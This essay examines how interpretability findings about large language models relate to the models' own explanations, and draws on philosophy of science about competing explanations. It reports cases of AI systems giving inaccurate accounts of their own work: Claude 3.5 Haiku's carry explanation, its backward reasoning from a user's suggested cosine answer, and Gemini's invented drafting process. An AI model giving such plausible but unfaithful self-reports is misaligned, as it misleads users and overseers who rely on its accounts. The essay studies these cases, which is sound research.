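# How mechanistic explanations and self-reports of AI behaviour relate

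## Two ways to answer "why did the model do that?"

A large language model is a program that continues text. There are two ways to find out why it gave a particular answer. Researchers can trace the internal computation that produced the answer, which gives them a mechanistic explanation. Because the model's output is language, they can also ask it and get a self-report, which is a statement by the model about its own reasons, states or method. The two sometimes differ, and it is not obvious what to conclude when they do.

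A simple sum shows the difference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how most schools teach addition. That working is correct, but the computation the team found inside the model looks different.

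Two processes run there in parallel. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other tracks only final digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Neither gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This description is simplified. The fuller diagram in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, includes a third path with a precision between the other two.

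Lindsey and colleagues found the same components at work when the model completed a bare "36+59=" and when it answered the question in conversation. They checked this by tracing how it produced the 95 in the conversational version as well, because the model might have used different methods for the two prompts.

They suggest that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, so it reproduces the kind of explanation people give. It learned to add because training adjusts a model's internal connections until its predictions are right, which reinforces any method that works, whether or not a person has ever described it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same account, hedged with "may". The caution is apt because the team traced how the model computed 95,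 but not how it produced the explanation about carrying.

Other models show similar parallel processing, though the details vary. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several open models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama-3 models use the same compact set of rule-of-thumb neurons for bare sums, word problems and code.

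### How researchers look inside

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and layers of artificial neurons between them process each position separately. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations. The activations at the last position at the top of the stack give a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Researchers call each run a forward pass.

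Anyone who has the model can print out every activation, but the activations are hard to interpret. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, and researchers suspect that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a much larger number of units, called features. There are 30 million of them, and only a few are active at any moment. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers interpret as standing for a concept, usually by looking at the texts in which it is active. For arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues could be more thorough. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a square, with one number along each side. A feature that tracks the approximate size of the total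 appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks final digits appears as a regular grid of points.

A circuit is a set of features that feed into one another and together carry out a computation. To find the circuit behind a given answer, the team draws an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the features active on that prompt and the arrows show how much each one contributed to the next. They then prune whatever contributed little. For the sum, one chain runs from "ends in 9" through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and on to "the sum ends in 5". The middle feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the team calls such features lookup tables.

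The graph is still only a hypothesis. It describes the imitation network, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and the researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A feature might also be active without having any important effect. To test a causal claim, researchers deliberately change some activations in the original model and check whether later activations and the output change as the graph predicts.

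In their plainest example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas becoming active in between. If that intermediate step is real, replacing it should change the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

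Ameisen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the addition circuit. When they reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed while the path for rough size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they reversed the features for the numbers' rough size, that path weakened and the last-digit path kept working. This is good evidence that the paths are separable. They advise taking interpretations of the exact wrong answers "with a grain of salt". The 98 has the original tens digit and the final digit of 9+9, but by the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, and the model answered 91.

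The model also uses the lookup feature when nobody has asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in an academic citation where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model could get the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When they swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

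### What counts as a self-report

The reply about carrying the 1 is an explanation given after the answer. People also use "self-report" for other things, and these relate to the computation they describe in different ways.

A model produces an explanation after the fact through further computation. By the time it writes "I added the ones", the 95 is already part of the text, and the model runs again for each new token on input that includes its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a self-explanation as "a further forward pass conditioned on the answer already given" and points out that nothing guarantees that this computation is connected to whatever drove the decision. The model could build a reasonable story from the question and the answer alone, just as a stranger who had only read the conversation could.

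*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong as a claim about architecture. Attention layers let later positions draw on activations from earlier ones, so when the model explains itself, it may have access to some trace of how it reached 95. Whether it uses that trace is a separate question that needs to be tested by experiment.

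A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model computes its answer from input that includes this text, so the text can help cause the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on an open model, Olmo-3, as it worked through additions in writing. He blocked the model's attention to particular passages of its working and measured how far its later predictions shifted. In the finished model, blocking a passage about a carry shifted them more than blocking a random passage. An explanation written after the 95 cannot have affected it in this way.

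A chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still be an inaccurate record of how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues compared a problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku could do, the square root of 0.64, with one it could not, the cosine of 23423. In the first case, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. The second problem also involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and the researchers told the model that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The model did use this written value to reach its final answer, but it had not calculated the cosine as the text implied.

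Some self-reports describe the model's current internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested such reports by inserting a known state into the model. He recorded the activation pattern associated with text in capital letters, added it to Claude Opus 4.1's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In the example he gives, the model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without the injection, it reported none. Even when the strength and location of the injection were well chosen, the model detected it in only about 20 per cent of trials.

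Finally, a model may describe a general disposition, such as what it tends to prefer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products on behalf of invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to weights on noise, price and other attributes. The training data contained his choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers. Such a report describes a pattern across many choices, so no single forward pass makes it true or false. The researchers therefore recovered the weights from those choices and checked how closely the reported weights correlated with them.

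### Faithfulness, plausibility and grounding

That correlation measures faithfulness, the accuracy of a self-report about what drove the behaviour. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which Herrewijnen and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it fits human reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) drew this contrast early on for language models and warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations might make them more plausible but less faithful.

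Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a good example of how much a model's self-report can differ from the way it produced its output. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. The model had no means of reading anything aloud and produced the poem without a drafting stage, though a human poet might well work the way it described.

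A self-report is grounded if it depends causally on the state or process it describes, so that changing the property would change the report (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026). A report can be accurate without being grounded. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model", but it may say this only because its developers trained it to, without drawing on anything about its own architecture. A program with a different design and the same training would presumably say the same thing and be wrong.

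The injected capitals are the opposite case. The experimenter changed the model's state and the report changed with it, as grounding requires, at least for the part that named the concept. The model also called the injected thought overly intense, which Lindsey notes may be embellishment, so a reply can be only partly grounded.

Atkinson and colleagues encountered the difference between accuracy and grounding in their own data. All but the smallest of their models described their preferences better than chance before any training on the invented characters. They guess that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Most people would prefer a quiet washing machine, and a model that has absorbed this can choose the quiet one and also report that quietness matters. Its report can then score highly for faithfulness even if it did not draw on the process that produced the choice.

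Researchers disagree about how direct the causal link has to be. Comșa and Shanahan also asked an older Gemini model whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. When the setting was low, the model answered correctly and justified its answer by saying that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting affects the text and the text affects the report. Lindsey's definition would exclude it, because he requires the influence to run inside the model and not through its own output. He is looking for privileged access, meaning the ability of a model to know something about itself that an outside observer could not infer from the same text.

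Establishing grounding takes interventions on the explanation itself, not just reading more conversations. Suppose a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, but the explanation never mentions the hint. *What Would Falsify It?* observes that two accounts fit this equally well. The computation behind the explanation may not have used the hint at all, or it may have used the hint without naming it. Researchers have begun to carry out interventions to tell these apart.

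The reply about carrying the 1 is plausible, as it is what a competent pupil would write. Its grounding is unknown, because the researchers traced how the model produced 95, not how it produced the explanation. Its faithfulness depends on how one reads it. As a record of the steps that led to 95, it looks false, because it omits the model's estimate of the size of the sum and describes a carry, which is not among the steps that Lindsey and colleagues report. Yet the reply does say that the model added 6 and 9, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 contributed a large part of the answer. The reply may therefore be incomplete rather than false, and it would be closer to the truth if further testing found a carrying step. (Dalton could read carries from Olmo-3's activations but could not reliably control the sum by changing them.) The model may also have answered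 a different question from the one the researchers were investigating. "How did you get that?" is what a teacher asks a pupil, and the teacher often wants working that shows the answer is right, which the model supplied.

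## When two explanations compete and when they do not

Two explanations can both be right if the teacher and the researcher are asking different questions. Philosophers of science disagree about whether two explanations that answer the same question can both be right and still be rivals.

### Why this rather than that

Most why-questions contain an unspoken "rather than". The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton (apocryphal, according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* on the blog Evolving Thoughts). A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. A hard childhood might answer the priest's question without competing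 with Sutton's answer.

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, built a theory on this idea. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and said that such a question has three parts. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner compares it with. The relevance relation determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer.

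"Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95" covers several facts to explain. The path that tracks final digits is the main part of why it answered 95 rather than 94. The path that estimates the size of the sum matters more in explaining why it answered 95 rather than 85. It wrote 95 rather than a paragraph of working because the prompt asked for one word. These explanations involve different causes, and none of them is evidence against the others.

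Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, argued that a good answer to such a question cites a difference between the two cases, much as John Stuart Mill's method of difference compares cases that are alike except in one respect. He also argued that "P rather than Q" does not simply mean "P and not Q". The stock example is paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, that explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis. It does not fully explain why Jones developed it, since most people with syphilis never do.

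Interventions on a model produce explanations of this kind. Swapping Texas features for California ones helps explain why the model originally answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not why it named a capital rather than, for example, asking what the user meant.

This idea can be abused to defend a bad explanation by finding some question that it answers. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict what counts as relevant. James Woodward's account makes this abuse harder. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) summarises his view as holding that context fixes the contrast class, after which the quality of an explanation does not depend on context. This seems the right standard for self-reports. Once the question is why the model produced 95 rather than 94, whether a carry helped to make that difference is a matter of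 fact.

Two explanations can seem to conflict only because they explain different contrasts. In *Do customs compete with conditioning?*, Todd Jones looks for other sources of apparent conflict in the social sciences, where researchers give biological, psychological, economic and historical accounts of the same behaviour. He describes two families of accounts that seem to compete but do not.

In one group of cases, the accounts explain different facts that people describe in similar words. An account of how training shaped Claude 3.5 Haiku and an account of its active features can both look like answers to "Why did it say 95?" The training account explains why the model has an addition circuit, while the feature account explains what that circuit did with 36 and 59.

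In the other family, the accounts are parts or versions of a single explanation. For example, one researcher might say that a lookup feature was active and another that the model had memorised the result of adding a 6 and a 9, and both would be describing the same thing. But Jones does not think every conflict can be resolved this way. He argues that an explanation by custom usually has some real competitors, and that these usually undermine it.

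Jones and Pravica (2017), in *When Do Scientific Explanations Compete?*, attribute some of the confusion to rules of discourse that make compatible explanations sound incompatible. For instance, a driver who blames a crash on ice may seem to be denying that speed contributed.

### Rivals as complete explanations

In *Explanatory Rivals and the Ultimate Argument*, Finnur Dellsén argues that hypotheses are rivals only if they cannot both be true. His argument concerns inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Only one hypothesis in a set can be better than all the others. If compatible hypotheses counted as rivals, accepting one would prevent us from accepting another, however strong the evidence for both, which Dellsén finds absurd.

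Lipton's own example of a dead computer seems to refute this. He noticed that the computer was unplugged, so he did not infer that a fuse had blown. Both could have been true, but once he knew about the cable, he no longer had any reason to believe that a fuse had blown.

Dellsén replies that two larger claims compete in this case. One is that the unplugged cable, together with background facts such as the computer's need for electricity, is the complete explanation of the failure. The other is that the blown fuse, together with background facts, is the complete explanation. These claims cannot both be true, because a complete explanation contains all the information relevant to what it explains. An icy road, for example, is only a partial explanation of a crash if the car was also going fast on ordinary tyres. We can infer that the cable was unplugged if the best complete explanation includes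 that fact, even if nobody has written the whole explanation out.

How much a complete explanation contains depends on one's theory of explanation. On David Lewis's causal theory, it would contain the event's entire causal history. Dellsén also counts the claim that a fact has no explanation as a rival to proposed explanations of it. There may be no explanation, for example, of why a uranium atom decays at one moment and not a nanosecond later.

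On this view, a vague explanation does not compete with a more specific one that implies it. "The hint in the prompt moved the answer" implies "something in the prompt moved the answer", so the vague explanation is always at least as probable. If the two were rivals, and the more probable rival always counted as the better explanation, the specific one could never be better. Dellsén uses the same reasoning against Arthur Fine, who argued that a theory's success is always better explained by its being right about everything observable than by its being true. A true theory is also right about everything observable, so Dellsén does not count these explanations as rivals.

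On his account, a self-report and a mechanistic explanation seldom compete as they stand. Suppose a model reports that it chose an answer because of its working, and an experiment shows that a hint in the prompt also had an effect. The two conflict only if the self-report means that the working was the whole explanation.

Leah Henderson's *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by separating general theories from specific hypotheses. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Some scientists attribute it to an asteroid impact alone, and others to an impact combined with volcanic eruptions. The two hypotheses can look compatible because both include the impact.

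Henderson represents each explanation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In one diagram, only the impact has an arrow to the extinction, while in the other, the eruptions have one too. These are different causal structures, and the world can have only one of them.

Henderson argues that the one-cause diagram is a different theory from the two-cause diagram, even though setting the strength of one arrow to zero in the two-cause diagram gives the same predictions, because a theory is more than the set of predictions it can generate. She gives the example of a chemical reaction whose rate might depend linearly or quadratically on the concentration of a reactant. A chemist who proposes the quadratic theory allows for a second kind of reaction, even if its contribution is too small to detect, while a chemist who proposes the linear theory rules it out.

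This distinction is harder to apply inside a neural network, where many components may each slightly affect the output. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku leave out whatever contributed little, so a missing arrow does not rule out a small effect.

### Competition by degrees

Schupbach and Glass (2017) argue in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* that hypotheses can compete even when both could be true. They imagine a detective who doubts that Smith and Jones carried out a robbery together, because the two are sworn enemies. Smith's guilt makes Jones's guilt less likely without ruling it out. This is direct competition, which comes in degrees.

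Hypotheses can also compete indirectly, through the evidence. An asteroid impact does not make volcanic eruptions less likely, but if the impact is enough to account for the extinction, the extinction gives us little further reason to believe in the eruptions. Some scientists have argued against the volcanic hypothesis in this way. Their opponents reply that the evidence is much more probable given both causes than given the impact alone. If so, the two hypotheses may not compete at all.

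Schupbach and Glass make this precise with probabilities, which they treat as a rational person's degrees of belief. Call the two hypotheses H and H′ and the evidence E, and write Pr(H | H′, E) for the probability of H given that H′ and E are true. The hypotheses compete when

Pr(H | H′, E) < Pr(H | E)

In other words, someone who knows the evidence and then learns that H′ is true should become less confident of H. To measure how strongly they compete, Schupbach and Glass define

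Comp(H, H′ / E) = ½ [ log( Pr(H | ¬H′, E) / Pr(H | H′, E) ) + log( Pr(H′ | ¬H, E) / Pr(H′ | H, E) ) ]

where ¬ means "not". Each term compares how probable one hypothesis is if the other is false with how probable it is if the other is true. Comp is positive when the hypotheses compete, zero when they are irrelevant to each other, and negative when they support each other. It becomes infinite when they cannot both be true, so mutual exclusion is the extreme case of competition.

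Comp is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the same formula with E removed, so it measures how far the hypotheses count against each other before we consider the evidence. The indirect part measures how far each hypothesis weakens the support that E gives to the other. For H, the weakening is the log of Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | ¬H), which is the support E gives to H when we know nothing about H′, minus the log of Pr(E | H, H′) / Pr(E | ¬H, H′), which is the support that remains once we accept H′. The indirect part is the average of this difference and the corresponding one for H′.

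For example, suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Let H be the hypothesis that a hint in the prompt pushed the model towards B, and H′ the hypothesis that the model's own working did. A model can be pushed towards B and still give another answer. Suppose H and H′ are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.1. Then the prior probability is 0.01 that both the hint and the working pushed the model towards B, 0.09 that only the hint did, 0.09 that only the working did, and 0.81 that neither did.

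Suppose the model answers B with probability 0.8 if both the hint and the working push it towards B, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.08 if neither does. Schupbach and Glass plot a case with these numbers for two unnamed hypotheses. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.008 for both, 0.045 for the hint alone, 0.045 for the working alone and 0.0648 for neither, which add up to 0.1628. The two cases that include the hint add up to 0.053, so the probability of H given the answer is 0.053/0.1628, or about 0.33.

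Suppose an experiment then shows that the working pushed towards B. Only two possibilities remain, "both" at 0.008 and "the working alone" at 0.045. The probability of H falls to 0.008/0.053, or about 0.15.

The result depends heavily on what each cause can do alone:

| Probability of B with one cause alone | Pr(H given E) | Pr(H given H′ and E) | Comp (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
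| 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.47 | −1.35 |

When each cause alone gives the answer a probability of 0.5, the working can explain the answer fairly well, so learning about it removes much of the reason to suspect the hint. When each alone gives only 0.1, the answer is hardly more likely with the working alone than with neither cause. It is then surprising unless both causes were present, so learning about the working makes the hint more likely. The effect reverses near 0.25, where the product of the two single-cause probabilities equals the probability with both causes multiplied by the probability with neither.

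The direct part of Comp is zero throughout this table because the hypotheses are independent before the model answers, so all of the competition comes through the evidence. In the 0.5 case, the answer B is about 4.3 times as likely if the hint pushed as if it did not. Once we know that the working pushed, this ratio falls to 1.6. In the 0.1 case, knowing that the working pushed raises the ratio from about 2.1 to 8.

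Two explanations can compete for our belief even though both could be true of what happened inside the model. Even in the 0.5 case, seeing the answer raises the probability that both pushes are real from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The hint's final probability of 0.15 is also still higher than its initial 0.1.

An experiment showing that a hint influenced a model's answer does not by itself refute the model's report that the answer came from its working. How much doubt the experiment should raise depends on how often the model gives that answer with both the hint and the working, with each alone, and with neither. Researchers could estimate these rates by removing the hint, blocking the model's access to its working, or doing both.

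They would also have to check whether the hint and the working are independent, because a hint can shape the working. In the cosine problem, the user's suggested answer influenced the working, and both affected the final answer. In the 0.5 case, the two explanations no longer compete if the hint makes the working more likely to push towards B, raising that probability from 0.1 to about 0.3. The two proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction may not be independent either, since one group of geologists argues that the asteroid impact accelerated the eruptions.

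Schupbach and Glass raise an objection that may also bear on Dellsén and Henderson. They consider the suggestion that scientists are really asking which event was the primary cause of the extinction, which would make the hypotheses exclusive. They reply that this changes the question. "The impact was the primary cause of the extinction" already implies that the extinction happened, so it no longer makes sense to ask how likely an impact would make the extinction. The original hypotheses also still compete, whatever other hypotheses we consider alongside them. Dellsén's rivals seem open to the same complaint, since each of them already implies the fact it explains. But he is proposing what inference to the best explanation ought to compare, not describing what people usually mean by a rival. He can accept that learning about the working should lower our confidence in the hint.

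Schupbach and Glass also used simulations to measure the errors that result from treating compatible hypotheses as exclusive. They scored direct competition from −1 to 1 and ran ten million random cases at each level. Above about 0.5, a model that assumed exclusivity identified the most probable hypothesis more than 97 per cent of the time. Near −1, where the hypotheses entail each other, it did so 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was much worse at identifying every hypothesis that was more likely true than false. Its success rate on this task was already below 75 per cent at a competition level of 0.3, and it fell to 35 per cent near −1.

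This is a good reason not to treat the hint and the working as mutually exclusive explanations of an answer. It is a weaker argument against Dellsén and Henderson, because the simulated model had no option for "both". Dellsén can include a complete explanation with both causes, and Henderson can include a diagram with two arrows.

### When it is better to accept both

A conjunctive explanation combines two or more explanations of the same fact. Salmon thought such explanations were a problem for inference to the best explanation, which seems to require us to choose only one. Lipton replied that the rule applies only to competing explanations, so we need not choose among compatible ones.

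Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that this reply fails however one defines competition. If competitors must be incompatible, the rule no longer covers Lipton's favourite example. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why so many women in one maternity ward were dying of childbed fever. He considered three explanations that could all have been true together: the women's position during birth, fear caused by a priest who came to give the last rites, and infection from the hands of students who had been dissecting corpses.

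If competing explanations can both be true, the rule forbids some good inferences. Schupbach imagines two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, who hate each other and almost never work together. Moriarty always leaves a pendant marked "M", and Smith always floods the house. The police find a flooded house with the pendant inside. One man's guilt still makes the other's less likely, but the best conclusion is that both were there.

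Schupbach's solution is to let the "best explanation" be any combination of the hypotheses, such as "both" or "one or the other". His later paper, *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, gives a rule for when to add a second hypothesis, H′, to a first, H. Adding H′ makes the evidence, E, more likely by the factor Pr(E | H, H′) / Pr(E | H). It also carries a penalty of 1 / Pr(H′ | H, E), which grows as H′ becomes less probable. The addition is worthwhile if the gain is greater than the penalty.

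In the hint example, when each cause alone gives 0.1, the gain from adding the working is about 4.7 and the penalty is about 2.1, so "both" is a better explanation than the hint alone. When each alone gives 0.5, the gain is only about 1.5 and the penalty is about 6.6. The full measure behind this rule then favours the cautious conclusion that at least one of the two moved the answer. Even in the 0.1 case, where "both" beats either cause alone, drawing no conclusion scores slightly higher, because it was so unlikely at the start that both would move the answer.

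By design, the rule can select a less probable explanation because it is more informative, and Schupbach accepts that the best explanation may sometimes be more likely false than true. That may suit a doctor diagnosing Parkinson's disease, which usually results from genes and environment acting together. Someone who wants to know whether a self-report is true should still consider its probability.

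The hint and the working are also easy to combine, because both are causes of the same kind. Weinberger (2024), in *Jonah Schupbach and David Glass's Conjunctive Explanations*, distinguishes combining hypotheses within one framework from integrating elements of different frameworks. A circuit and a stated reason may need to be integrated. In the collection Weinberger reviewed, the psychologist Frank Keil argues that functional and mechanistic explanations often inform each other. But according to Schupbach and Glass's summary of his view in *Conjunctive Explanations*, whether they do has to be settled case by case.

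### Five relations between two explanations

Two explanations of a model's output can be related in at least five ways, and only exclusion prevents both from being true.

Two explanations may restate each other. For example, "a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active" and "the model used a memorised sum" can describe the same event in different vocabularies, so accepting both does not mean that the event had two causes.

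Two explanations of a model's answer may explain different things. One may explain why the model said 95 rather than 94, and the other why 95 is the right answer. Evidence for one then doesn't necessarily count for or against the other.

Two explanations may describe different parts of a process that are both needed to produce the result. For example, when a model adds two numbers to get 95, one part estimates the sum's size and another calculates its last digit, and neither gives 95 alone. If we know about one part and still can't easily explain the answer, we have more reason to look for the other.

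The result may be overdetermined, meaning that each cause would have been enough alone. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle, which otherwise rules out a second sufficient cause, makes an exception for overdetermination. When this happens, both explanations are true, but it is hard to find evidence for both. Suppose that in the hint example the probability of B is 0.8 whether one cause is present or both. Learning about the working would then reduce the probability of the hint from about 0.37 to 0.1, its value before the model answered, so the answer would not be evidence for or against the hint.

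Finally, the explanations may be incompatible. A model cannot have both calculated a cosine and worked backwards from the user's answer without calculating one, so at least one of those accounts is false. The reply about carrying the 1 is incompatible with the circuit for 95 only if the reply is meant as a record of the steps and the circuit includes every step that mattered.

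## The view that only one complete explanation can stand

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about whether an action that has a complete mechanistic explanation can also be explained by the person's reasons. In their example, a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, which the wind has blown onto a roof. A purposive explanation of the climb cites what he wanted and believed, and a mechanistic one cites nerve impulses and muscle contractions.

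### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that mechanistic and purposive explanations of the same behaviour could not both stand. He imagined a complete science of the nervous system that could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, any organism with a certain structure and in a certain neural state will make a certain movement. The neural state would be sufficient for the movement, and the laws would contain no reference to purposes.

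Malcolm's main argument starts from the claim that if the man climbed the ladder because he wanted his hat, he would not have climbed it if he hadn't wanted the hat. But if his neural state was sufficient for every movement he made, Malcolm reasoned, he would have moved in the same way whatever he wanted, so his desire played no part in his climbing.

Malcolm compared this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. Once we learn about the mechanism, we stop saying the man opened the door. A complete neural explanation of how his hand moved raises the same doubt about whether he moved his hand.

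One reply, which A. I. Melden had already made, is that purposes explain actions while nerves explain movements. Malcolm agreed that the two explanations use different concepts and in a sense explain different things, but he thought they would still conflict if someone offered both for the same climb.

He also denied that neural laws could turn out to be the deeper basis of purposive explanations. If going without food makes people hungry only through a chemical change in their tissues, then the chemical law is more basic, because the link between fasting and hunger depends on it. But the link between wanting and acting follows from what "want" means. If a man believes that he must climb a ladder to get his hat, and nothing deters or prevents him, but he doesn't climb, then he doesn't really want his hat. No experiment could refute this, and neuroscience could at most show that it applies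 to nobody because nobody wants anything.

This conclusion is hard to state consistently. Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts that Malcolm's imagined science is true provides a counterexample to it. Malcolm accepted that this paradox does not make the science false. In a postscript, he also admitted that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and he hoped someone would convincingly defend the opposite view.

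### Goldman and Davidson on reasons as causes

Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm in 1969. He agreed that, except in cases of overdetermination, a desire can cause a climb only if the climb would not have happened without it. But he denied that a sufficient neural state makes the desire unnecessary. Suppose it is a law of nature that a person intends to fetch a hat at a given moment if and only if their brain is in state N at that moment. Goldman called such a pair "simultaneous nomic equivalents", where "nomic" means "according to a law". Without the intention, the man would not have been in state N, so nothing sufficient for the climb would have been present. Goldman therefore rejected Malcolm's claim that the man would have climbed whatever he intended.

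Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, objects that an intention can be necessary in this sense without doing anything. He imagines laws of nature under which all oranges, and nothing else, have five pips, and only oranges cure a certain disease. Nothing without five pips could then cure the disease, but the cure might come entirely from the orange's chemistry. Like the pips, the intention could be necessary but contribute nothing to the result. The objection seems right. Goldman's reply defeats Malcolm's argument about what would have happened otherwise, but it doesn't show that the intention helps to produce the climb.

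Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. An essay on the website Internet Infidels illustrates his argument with a woman who has two reasons to enter someone's room: to wake the person and to get her glasses. Either reason would justify going in. Davidson holds that if she goes in for only one of them, it can only be because that reason caused her choice and the other did not. The essay argues instead that she can act "in order to" get her glasses without that phrase describing a cause.

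Davidson's distinction matters for self-reports because a reason can justify an answer without explaining how the model reached it. For example, if a model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, that justifies the answer, but the model may have computed the sum another way.

Davidson thought that reasons could be causes because each mental event that causes something physical is itself a physical event. In an analogy of Davidson's that Williamson quotes, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law of nature connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. The relevant law would describe the same two events in physical terms. Likewise, a desire might cause a climb under a law stated only in terms of neurons.

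Ted Honderich found a weakness in this. If someone puts green French pears on a scale and the pointer moves to two pounds, the pears move it because of their weight, not because they are green or French. Even if the man's desire is a neural event that causes his climb, the fact that it is a desire might matter no more to the climb than the pears' colour does to the pointer's movement.

### Kim's principle and its exceptions

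Kim reopened the dispute in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989). His principle is that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Malcolm had concluded that a neural explanation refutes a purposive one. Kim (1990) says in the abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, that the same behaviour can have both, but at least one must depend on the other or be incomplete.

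Kim considered Goldman's pair of equivalent causes "inherently unstable". If the intention and the neural state are each sufficient for the climb, then every human action seems to be overdetermined. If a law prevents either from occurring without the other, they could be two parts of one sufficient cause instead of two separate ones. The intention also cannot plausibly move the man's limbs by telekinesis, so it must work through his nerves. Kim thought these puzzles would disappear only once we knew how the intention and the neural state were related.

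He considered several ways in which two explanations of one event can coexist. Each requires giving up one of his two conditions.

If the intention is identical to the neural state, the two explanations describe one cause in different words. They are not independent, and Kim would say there is really only one explanation.

If the intention is distinct from the neural state but depends on it, there may be two explanations, but again they are not independent. The intention helps to explain the climb only because of the neural state it depends on. One form of dependence is supervenience, which means that two people cannot differ mentally without also differing physically.

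An explanation that cites only a partial cause is incomplete. In the earlier example of a fast car on an icy road, neither the ice nor the speed was sufficient alone.

Two explanations are not independent if they cite links in the same causal chain. If an earthquake cracks a dam and the resulting flood destroys a bridge, we can explain the loss of the bridge by the earthquake or by the flood. These explanations do not compete, because the earthquake caused the flood.

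Overdetermination is harder to reconcile with the principle, because each cause is sufficient and neither depends on the other. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, discusses Kim's two examples, a fire started by both faulty wiring and lightning, and a man shot dead by two assassins. Kim suggested that an explanation that omits either cause is incomplete, even though the cause it names was sufficient. He was also willing to exempt overdetermination from the principle instead.

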